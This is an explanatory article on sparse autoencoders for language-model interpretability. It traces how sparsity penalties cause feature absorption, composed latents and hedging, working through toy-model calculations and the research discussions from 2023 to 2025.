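# Feature absorption and composed latents in sparse autoencoders: when sparsity works against clean concepts

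## Sparse autoencoders, and what a latent for a single concept would be

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components, chosen from the thousands or millions it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings, use these components as candidate units of explanation. One component might stand for Korean text, another for the names of American cities.

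The method depends on sparsity, which means that only a few components may be active at a time. But sparsity also favours components that do not match single concepts. For example, a component for American cities can fail to activate on Detroit because a more specific component activates instead. A single component can also represent blue squares where an analyst would have wanted one for blue and another for square. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to establish whether, and when, the sparsest description of a network's activity can also match its components to concepts.

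### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. The activation defines a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. The individual entries, called neurons, mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

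The linear representation hypothesis moves the search from neurons to directions, which can run across many neurons at once. On this view a network represents a concept as a fixed direction in activation space, and an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, a property that the network represents, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives the vector for "queen". The hypothesis has known exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes among them features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and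 treats linearity as a useful approximation in some settings. Absorption and composition can occur even when every feature is a single direction.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 512 properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features than dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference: when one feature is active, the activation also points slightly along the directions of others, which then look weakly active. Elhage and colleagues argue that interference is tolerable when features are sparse. If each feature is absent most of the time, two overlapping ones are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can remove the small false signals. They trained a toy network with five features and two dimensions.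 It stored only the two most important features when all five were always active, but more than two, in directions no longer all perpendicular, when the features were rarely active.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how much two directions overlap. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a synthetic data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. For real language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise without it.

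### The autoencoder and its loss

If activations are sums of overlapping directions, someone who sees only the activations has to work out both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder learns to do this in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and z is a longer list of numbers, one for each latent, the autoencoder's learned unit. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, and multiplying by E measures how far the activation points along each row. The offset c shifts the result, and the nonlinear function σ sets most entries to zero. In the basic version, σ is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. The decoder multiplies each column of D by the matching entry of z, then adds the results and the offset b to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number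 of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went up to 16 million on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

Much of the literature also calls latents "features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reserve "latent" for the unit that the autoencoder learns, to distinguish it from a feature of the data. The distinction matters here because researchers dispute whether the two coincide.

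Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, grows as the code z becomes less sparse, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the first. (Some versions add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing.) Neither term measures whether a latent matches a concept, so any match has to be a by-product of reconstructing well with few latents.

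The natural choice for S is L0, the number of latents active on an input. But L0 gives gradient descent no gradient to follow, because lowering an entry of z from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged. The early autoencoders therefore used L1, the sum of the sizes of the active entries, instead. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain two side effects in *Jumping Ahead*. First, L1 penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks them. For a single latent of unit length and a feature of strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the strength even when it has found exactly the right direction. Second, the autoencoder can lower the penalty without making z any sparser. Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers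 usually prevent this by fixing the decoder columns at length one.

Later variants control the number of active latents more directly. TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest entries of z for each input and zeroes the rest, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. But k is the same for every input, and some inputs plausibly contain more to encode than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so the number of active latents can vary by input. In the paper's tests, some inputs used a single latent and others more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

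The JumpReLU method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the method can determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Training directly penalizes L0, the number of active latents. Because L0 provides no useful gradient, training uses an estimate based on values close to the threshold.

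TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU avoid the shrinkage, but training still favors descriptions with fewer active latents, because using fewer either lowers the penalty or leaves room in the budget for latents that reduce the error elsewhere.

### Why researchers expected sparsity to recover the features

Even if the directions were already known, finding the strengths would mean solving for thousands of unknowns from 512 numbers, a problem with infinitely many solutions. Bricken and colleagues compare it to inverting a very rectangular matrix, and note that it is possible only because the answer is sparse. If only a handful of the strengths are nonzero, very few combinations will fit.

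The idea has a history in neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a network to reconstruct natural images with few active units. The units came to resemble cells of the visual cortex that respond to oriented patterns at one spot in the field of view. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the situation that superposition would create.

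Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder about as simple as one of the network's own layers is less likely to do this.

None of this guarantees the right answer. Suppose there are three feature directions in a plane: east, north and north-east. An activation that points north-east with length 1 could come from the north-east feature alone, or from east and north together at strength 0.71 each. Sparsity favours the first explanation, which is correct only if the network was representing north-east. Classical results on dictionary learning guarantee recovery when the directions overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language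 models. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder is as sparse as possible but explains nothing, because it has a latent for every possible direction and can reconstruct any input perfectly with just one.

### When a latent fires and what it writes

Each latent has a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder. The encoder row, together with the offset and any threshold, determines when the latent fires. The decoder column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Researchers sometimes force the two directions to be equal, which makes a tied autoencoder, but ordinarily the directions can diverge during training.

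This freedom matters most for features that form a hierarchy. Two features are parent and child if the child never occurs without the parent, but the parent can occur without the child. Every golden retriever is a dog, so "golden retriever" is a child of "dog", which is a child of "animal". Plain correlation is a weaker relation, in which two features occur together more often than by chance but each also occurs without the other.

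Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that absorption affects the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder. The parent's latent fails to fire when the child is present, as when a latent for "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short". Its decoder still writes only the parent's direction, so examining its decoder column alone would not reveal the problem. The child's latent fires at the right times, but its decoder writes some of the parent's direction as well as its own.

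### Precision, recall and alignment with concepts

Since a latent either fires or does not, we can grade it as a classifier for a concept. Precision is the share of its firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. If a text mentions American cities 1,000 times and a latent fires 800 times, 760 of them on those mentions, its precision is 760/800, or 0.95, and its recall is 760/1,000, or 0.76. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.84.

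Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires. This tests precision reasonably well but hardly tests recall, because those passages don't include the cases the latent missed. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the unit responds to "stop" in general. As a detector of "stop", the unit has perfect precision but misses every other use of the word. Absorption is also a failure of recall, so someone reading only the passages where a latent fires can easily overlook it.

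A dictionary is concept-aligned if each of its latents fires on all and only the cases of one feature and writes only that feature's direction. Researchers can check both conditions with synthetic data, because they chose the directions and know when each feature was active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with true features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, and report the average over the pairs. They also compute precision, recall and F1 for each latent against the feature that its decoder direction matches best. For comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial autoencoder whose decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions of that data set and whose encoder returns the true strengths. It scores perfectly on both measures by construction, but it omits the other 12,288 features, so a dictionary can be perfectly aligned and still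 incomplete.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers label inputs for a concept they care about and train a probe, a linear classifier, on the model's activations. They can then compare the latent's firing with the labels or the probe's predictions, and its decoder direction with the probe's direction. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with known features, because the probe's direction is itself an estimate and may pick up anything that tends to accompany the label. The researchers also choose which concepts to test. Gao and colleagues, who tested latents against 61 labelled classification tasks, acknowledge that such a test makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. If no latent matches a label, the autoencoder may have failed, or the network may never have represented that concept as a single feature.

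### Splitting, absorption, composition and hedging

Splitting, absorption, composition and hedging are easy to confuse, because in each case latents fail to match single concepts. In splitting, a wider dictionary has several latents where a narrower one has a single latent. This can be harmless, since a latent for capital L and another for small l together cover the letter. In absorption, the parent and child concepts both have latents, but the parent's latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept. A composed latent can entirely replace the separate latents for its parts, which need not be parent and child. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identified hedging, which occurs when one of two related features has no latent of its own and affects both the encoder and the decoder.

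| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent of a narrower dictionary | One latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as characters) gives way to three, for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII |
| Feature absorption | The parent's latent stays silent on some of its cases, where a child's latent writes the parent's direction | The latent for cities in the USA does not fire on "Detroit"; a Detroit latent fires and also writes "city in the USA" |
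| Composition | One latent stands for several features that occur together | One latent for "blue square" does the work of a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square" |
| Feature hedging | A latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own | In a dictionary without a latent for "dog", the latent for "animal" leans towards the "dog" direction |

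## 2023 to early 2024: the warning that sparsity favours fused properties

The worry about fused properties began with *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note that compared several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes. Its examples came from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on coding in the brain. In a local code, each neuron stands for one combination, such as a red circle, so three colours and three shapes need nine neurons. In a compositional code, three neurons stand for the colours and three for the shapes, and a red circle activates one colour neuron and one shape neuron.

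Olah thought the compositional code much easier to interpret, because an analyst has to understand only the parts and not every combination of them. But a local code, which has one neuron per combination, allows some computations that a compositional code rules out. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. In a compositional code, it has one weight each for black, white, circle and triangle. To fire for both wanted objects, it needs these weights to add up to more than twice its threshold, but to stay inactive for both unwanted objects, it needs them to add up to no more than that. No weights meet both conditions, but the task is trivial with a local code.

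Olah also pointed out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on a local code. It would add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles, although no neuron stands for red alone. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the property separately.

The note's main claim was that composition and superposition compete for space. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns of activity, so they can represent four properties that combine freely, or 16 objects that never occur together, but not 16 properties that combine freely. A network can use both composition and superposition if only a few properties are present at a time, because most combinations then never occur.

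### More than a hundred latents for "the"

Five months later, Bricken and colleagues found what looked like a local code. One of their wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Their 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of next words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Their 16,384-latent dictionary had more specific ones, including "the" in machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), in abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup") and in gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian").

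They had not expected this, and considered two explanations. The network might have one feature for "the" and others for the contexts, which the dictionary fuses, or it might really have a feature for each combination. They supported the first explanation by noting that local codes are sparser than compositional ones, and that the L1 penalty "may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity".

Still, they thought the network was probably partly responsible. If "the" and "physics" are separate features, their effects on the scores of possible next words can only add up. "Lagrangian" then gets the same boost from the physics context whether or not the last word was "the". A feature for the combination can add a boost that applies only when both are present, which makes the prediction sharper. The same limit on separate features applies to the black circles and white triangles.

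Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary summarises this set more coarsely. If so, splitting brings the dictionary closer to the true features. They observed that the finer latents differ in the words they predict as well as in when they fire. This doesn't decide between the explanations, because a latent that writes the sum of a "the" direction and an "algebra" direction would also raise the probability of "subgroup" through the algebra direction.

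### What a pair latent costs

An example with three colours and three shapes makes precise the remark that local codes are sparser. Each of the nine pairs is equally likely, and the network represents each property as a unit vector orthogonal to the other five. A red triangle then produces the activation r + t, the sum of the red and triangle vectors.

A dictionary with six single-property latents reconstructs this perfectly with two active latents, each at strength 1, so L0 = 2 and L1 = 2. A dictionary with nine pair latents also reconstructs it perfectly, but with only one active latent. Decoder columns have length 1 and r + t has length √2, so the pair latent has direction (r + t)/√2 and activates at strength √2, which gives L0 = 1 and L1 ≈ 1.41.

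An ordinary encoder can pick out the right pair. If the row for the red-triangle latent is r + t, it gives 2 on a red triangle, 1 on a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 on anything neither red nor a triangle. An offset of −1 then leaves the latent active only on red triangles.

The saving grows with the number of fused properties. For k properties of equal strength, separate latents add k to the L1 penalty, while a single fused latent adds √k. Fusing requires a wider dictionary, since ten colours and ten shapes need 20 single-property latents but 100 pair latents. The usual loss doesn't penalise width, though a measure that counts bits instead of active latents would. The saving also depends on each object having one colour and one shape. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, six single-property latents are enough, while nine pair latents fire if each responds whenever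 both its properties are present.

Real features presumably vary in strength. Suppose the red component has strength a and the triangle component has strength b, and the two vary independently. The pair latents alone can no longer reconstruct the activation exactly, because each one adds equal amounts of colour and shape. But a dictionary with both kinds of latent can use the pair latent for the amount the two strengths share and a single-property latent for the excess. For a = 1 and b = 0.6, the pair latent supplies 0.6 of each property, with an L1 penalty of 0.85, and the red latent adds the remaining 0.4. The total penalty is 1.25, compared with 1.6 for the two single-property latents.

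| Dictionary | Latents | L0, strengths 1 and 1 | L1, strengths 1 and 1 | L0, strengths a ≠ b | L1, strengths a ≠ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single properties | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | a + b |
| Pairs | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | No exact reconstruction | No exact reconstruction |
| Pairs and single properties | 15 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 min(a, b) + \|a − b\| |

So when the strengths differ, using the pair latent still lowers the L1 penalty but leaves L0 unchanged. This assumes the best possible code, which a single-layer encoder can't compute exactly. The pair latent would have to fire in proportion to the smaller of a and b, but the encoder can only compute a weighted sum with a cut-off for each latent.

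An L0 penalty can favour the pair latent once the autoencoder can trade some error for sparsity. Suppose that each active latent adds λ to the loss and that squared error counts in full. Alone, the pair latent reconstructs the two properties best by writing (a + b)/2 of each, which leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2. Its loss is then λ + (a − b)²/2, compared with 2λ for two separate latents and no error, so the pair latent has the lower loss when λ exceeds (a − b)²/2. For a = 1 and b = 0.6, this happens once λ is above 0.08. If one property is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other, keeping only the stronger property gives a lower loss than using the pair latent.

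### Till's argument

Till (2024) argued in the LessWrong forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the incentive to fuse could also hide features altogether. Till used "true feature" to mean, roughly, a direction that encodes one understandable quantity, has a causal role in the network and is not a combination of other features.

The example has three such features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common, and when they occur together, their proportions are roughly fixed. Feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent, but the autoencoder may do better with one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together. It then has no latent for feature 3, and one can't tell from the dictionary that it is missing.

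Whether this exchange lowers the loss depends on how often the features occur. If all strengths are 1 and the loss is squared error plus λ times L1, each joint appearance of features 1 and 2 reduces the loss by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4, where the last term allows for the shrinkage that L1 causes. Each appearance of feature 3 increases it by (1 − λ/2)². At λ = 0.1, the exchange lowers the total loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 16 times as often as feature 3. At λ = 0.3, about five times is enough. Frequency differences that large are surely common in language, so the argument needs the fixed proportions but no extreme assumptions about frequency.

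One commenter on the post asked what encoder would achieve the saving, since an input with only feature 1 also points partly along the combined direction. Another commenter supplied one. If x and y are the strengths of the two features, its three latents compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1). When x and y are always 0 or 1, exactly one latent fires whether the input has feature 1, feature 2 or both. But if x can be 2, the combined latent also fires on feature 1 alone.

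Till considered whether a wider dictionary would help. A fourth latent would leave room for feature 3, but if the proportions of features 1 and 2 vary, the autoencoder might use it for another mixture of them instead. Even in a dictionary wide enough for every feature and mixture, the single features would be hard to find among combinations that differ only slightly.

This led Till to reinterpret feature splitting. Suppose the network has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology. A narrow dictionary would have room for the common combination of "the" and mathematics, and a wider one could add the rarer combination of all three. The latents would become more specific with width even though the network's features stayed the same. They would also cluster, because latents that share a component are similar. If the features are at right angles, a latent for "the" plus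 mathematics and a latent for "the" plus physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But Bricken and colleagues' account, in which the network itself has specific features with similar effects, also predicts clusters, so the clusters they found don't favour either account.

As a remedy, Till proposed to add a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder columns, which would discourage latents with shared components. Till also suggested a test: if the direction of "'the' in mathematical prose" is roughly the sum of a "the" direction and a mathematics direction, and the same holds for many other groups, splitting is probably an artefact. (Researchers began to look for such sums in real dictionaries later in 2024.)

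Early results in the comments were inconclusive. One reader trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on a one-layer language model and found that such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. That shows the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but not that it produces better latents. Another found that the latents in a dictionary for the language model GPT-2 small were much closer to one another than random directions are, which both accounts of splitting predict. A third posted a toy model with known, perpendicular features in which the autoencoder had not learned any of the features separately.

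### Four features in two dimensions

Three weeks after Till's post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used toy data to study almost the simplest case in which composition can occur. The data had four features in two sets, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other, like two colours and two shapes. Each sample contained exactly one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs were equally likely.

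They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two hidden numbers and recover all four from them. The network placed x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one line and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. This surprised them because each feature was present in half the samples, and earlier toy models had stored uncorrelated features in superposition only when those features were rare. Opposite directions work here because x₁ and x₂ never occur together.

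They then trained sparse autoencoders on the two hidden numbers, with four latents and an L1 penalty. If we draw the features as right, left, up and down, a latent for a single feature lies along an axis, and a latent for an equal pair lies along a diagonal. There are as many pairs as features in this set-up, so the pair latents need no extra width.

In the first data set, both features in a sample had the same strength, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers trained five autoencoders at one setting, each from a different random start, and plotted the directions they learned. All five learned some latents that lay off the axes, and only one found any true features. A grid search over five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five penalty weights, from 0.01 to 1, didn't solve the problem. Every autoencoder trained on 128 million samples.

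In the second data set, the two strengths varied independently. The researchers expected this to make the pairs less prominent, but the autoencoders learned them more cleanly than before at almost every setting. A few autoencoders learned the single features at high learning rates and low penalties, but other random starts at those settings reached a lower loss with pair latents.

These data contain only pairs, so a latent for each pair is arguably the sensible answer. The third data set therefore left one feature out of 75% of the samples. Each of the four features appeared alone in 18.75% of samples, and each pair appeared in 6.25%. More autoencoders learned the true features, but many still didn't, and Anders and colleagues saw no reliable trend with learning rate or penalty.

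They also tried two versions of Till's proposed remedy, and neither helped. A penalty on the average cosine similarity is the same whether the latents lie along the diagonals or the axes, because rotating four directions that are at right angles or opposite to one another doesn't change their similarities. With absolute values, as Till had suggested, some latents collapsed onto each other. If two latents are identical and at right angles to the other two, each has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the rest. To reach a useful position, one of the duplicates must pass through a point 45 degrees away, where all three values are 0.71 and the penalty is more than twice as high. Anders and colleagues warned that the penalty might still work in larger models. The toy case is unusually unfavourable because its features include opposite pairs, which the absolute value penalises as much as duplicates.

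### The dispute over the true directions

Anders and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty had led the autoencoders away from the true features. In the comments, a reader named Ali replied that the autoencoders had succeeded. An autoencoder trains only on the two hidden numbers, which can't be used to tell which directions the researchers had chosen as features. The same points could have come from features along the diagonals. Ali thought no more could be asked of the autoencoders, since they had found four directions that could describe all the data.

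Another reader, Lawrence, thought the problem was worse because the data favoured the diagonals. When the two strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal. Representing a point with two single-feature latents gives an L1 norm of twice the common strength, compared with 1.41 times for one diagonal latent. When the strengths are independent, the points fill a square, and Lawrence argued that the main directions of variation are again the diagonals.

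"Main directions" needs some care here. Lawrence meant principal components, the directions in which data vary most, but in both of these data sets the variance is the same in every direction. What distinguishes the diagonals is that all the points lie on them when the strengths are equal, and that the points reach furthest along them when the strengths are independent. This is enough for L1 to favour them. If the network stores the features at length one, one can work out the average L1 cost of a perfect reconstruction for either choice of latents:

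| Data | Average L1, latents on the axes | Average L1, latents on the diagonals | What the autoencoders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly directions off the axes, often not exactly diagonal |
| Pairs of independent strength | 1.00 | 0.94 | Diagonals at almost every setting |
| 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | Sometimes axes, sometimes not |

Anders accepted the criticism of the data with equal strengths, writing that its true features were not the intended ones, so the autoencoder "isn't really learning 'composed features'". Anders thought it would have been better to start with the independent strengths, and had not realised that the diagonals were special there. Anders also no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

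Ali's objection is weaker when the features' strengths are independent. The points then fill a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the two coordinates are statistically independent along the axes but not along the diagonals. The data therefore contain a trace of the chosen features, and a method that looked for independent directions could in principle have found the axes. The L1 penalty instead favoured the diagonals, although only by 6%. This is the best evidence in the post for Till's worry that the sparsity penalty can favour a different description from the one the data support.

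The L1 penalty is a poor explanation for cases where an autoencoder learned pairs from the data with 75% single features, although Anders and colleagues presented these data as the strongest case. The axes have a clearly lower L1 penalty here, because a feature that appears alone needs one latent on the axes but two on the diagonals. (By the same arithmetic, the axes have the lower penalty once about 22% of samples contain a single feature.) Training more probably settled on a solution that was worse by the autoencoder's own loss.

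Till noticed the same kind of failure in the data with equal strengths. The best solution there has every latent exactly on a diagonal, whatever the penalty weight, but very few settings came close. Till's post was about an objective that differs from what researchers want, but these autoencoders were also failing to optimise the objective they had. Till suspected that such a small model gets stuck easily. Anders agreed that the solutions looked poor in both error and L1 but couldn't explain why. In Anders's preliminary tests, larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often.

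Later work suggests that the difficulty extends beyond tiny models. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that, under its conditions, the best solutions recover the true features, but training can also settle in many worse solutions where latents still mix several features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four recent designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features in synthetic data, while explaining about 71% of the variance. We can't tell from a low recovery rate alone whether the objective or the training is at fault, so it helps to calculate the optimum first, as the toy data allow.

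Ali had also argued that a rotated set of directions might do no harm, as long as it covers the space. Anders disagreed. In the toy model, one can recover x₁ by adding half of one diagonal combination to half of another. In a language model, the dictionary might contain separate entries for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and Anders didn't know how to recover a feature for "the" from those, if the network has one.

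The toy network's output layer provides a better answer to Ali. The network had learned to output the four features separately, so this layer reads the hidden numbers along the axes. The researchers' choice of features was therefore not arbitrary for this network. But an autoencoder trained only on the hidden numbers has no access to the output layer. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) later argued more generally that methods using only activations are likely to find features of the activations rather than the features the model's computations use. By the same argument, a model may not use colours and shapes separately even if its activations factor neatly into them.

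None of this showed that the latents for "the" in language models were fused. It also didn't confirm Till's other prediction, that rare features would disappear, because every feature in the toy data was equally common and the four learned directions usually covered them all. Till replied that seeing this effect would require features of very unequal frequency.

An earlier result pointed the other way. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the company Conjecture, had reported in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) that autoencoders with an L1 penalty recovered the known features of a much larger toy data set almost completely. The data set had twice as many features as dimensions, and its features had unequal frequencies and were somewhat correlated. The result held across an almost tenfold range of penalty weights and for dictionaries with up to eight times as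 many latents as features.

Anders, too, expected recovery to improve with size. With two sets of ten features, each feature appears in a tenth of the samples but each pair in only a hundredth. However rare a pair is, though, representing two equally strong features with one latent still gives an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. If a larger autoencoder recovers single features from such data, it is probably because it has too few latents for a hundred pairs.

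Conjecture's measure could also have missed the problem. It takes each true feature's cosine similarity to the closest latent and averages these values. Extra latents don't affect the score, so a wide dictionary could contain every true feature and many fused ones and still score perfectly. Anders raised a related concern that an average over all features can hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones. He asked whether anyone had tested features that almost always occur together and almost never with anything else. The reader who had brought up Conjecture's result agreed that one would have to build such correlations into the data by hand.

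## Late 2024: why a parent and child feature lead to absorption

In the autumn of 2024, Chanin and colleagues built such a correlation into toy data in which one feature never occurred without another. They wanted to explain a failure they had found in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for "starts with S" did not fire on "short". The first version of their paper, in September, only suggested a cause. If a specific feature never occurs without a general one, one latent can cover both, so one is active instead of two. A companion forum post the next month, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tested this on features with known directions. A later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, added a proof.

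### A hole in the parent's encoder

The toy data had four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. Each feature had strength 1 when present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents and a very small L1 penalty, and trained on 100 million samples. When the features occurred independently, it learned one latent for each, whose encoder and decoder directions matched the feature's true direction.

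The researchers then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now occur only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". It was still present in 5% of samples, which is a fifth of feature 0's cases. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained perfect, but the other two changed:

| Latent | When it fires | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's (feature 0) | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | The direction of feature 0 |
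| Child's (feature 1) | Feature 1 is present | The directions of features 0 and 1 added together |

The parent's latent fired at 0.99 on a sample with feature 0 alone, but it did not fire on a sample with both features, where the child's latent fired at 1.42. The parent's encoder row now pointed along feature 0 and away from feature 1, so the two features' contributions cancelled whenever both were present. The researchers call this a hole in the encoder.

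### The proof

The proof follows a dictionary along a path from the intended solution to the absorbed one. Let f be the parent's direction and g the child's, both of length one and at right angles. A number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full absorption:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | f − δg | f |
| Child's | g | g + δf |

There are no offsets, both features have strength 1 when present, and the other latents are assumed to handle all other features perfectly. Three inputs are then possible:

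- With the parent alone, x = f. The parent's latent gives 1 and the child's gives 0, so the reconstruction is f.
- With both features, x = f + g. The parent's latent gives 1 − δ and the child's gives 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f + (g + δf) = f + g.
- With neither feature, both latents give 0.

So the reconstruction is perfect at every δ. The hierarchy matters because it rules out a fourth input, where the child appears without the parent. On that input the child's latent would output g + δf, and the squared error would be δ².

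Sparsity is therefore the only thing that changes along the path. If p₁₁ is the probability of both features and p₁₀ the probability of the parent alone, the two latents have an average L1 cost of

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. In the toy data p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so the cost drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof overstates this saving, because the child's decoder column grows along the path. Its length is √(1 + δ²), which reaches 1.41 at full absorption. With columns of length one, as is usual, the cost is

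p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

This also decreases until δ = 1, but only to 0.271. About two-fifths of the saving in the proof comes from the longer column, and the rest is a real incentive to absorb. The activation of 1.42 in the experiment is close to √2, the value needed with a column of length one.

An L0 penalty rewards absorption differently, because a latent that fires weakly counts as much as one that fires strongly:

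| δ | Parent's latent when both features are present | Average L1 in the proof | Average L1 with unit-length columns | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

L1 rewards every small step towards absorption, while L0 rewards only the last one. One might hope that this makes absorption harder for training to find. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has a budget of active latents and no L1 penalty, and still saw clear absorption. The data had 12 features at right angles. Ten of them occurred independently in 15% of samples each, the parent occurred in 40%, and the child occurred in 60% of the parent's cases. The budget was two latents per sample on average. (A caption gives it as 12, but a budget that large would hardly limit anything.)

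That budget was slightly too small for one latent per feature, since a sample contained 2.14 features on average. Full absorption lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90, which fits the budget. Training could plausibly reach absorption in small steps. When the budget is too small, BatchTopK drops the weakest activations. If it drops the parent's latent on samples with both features, the reconstruction lacks the parent's direction, and the child's latent can reduce the error by adding that direction to its own output. A budget of three would have had room for the true features, but nobody knows how many features an activation in a real language model contains.

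### Beyond one family of dictionaries

The proof compares only the dictionaries along its own path. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes weights of this form, so the proof doesn't rule out that a quite different dictionary would do better than full absorption.

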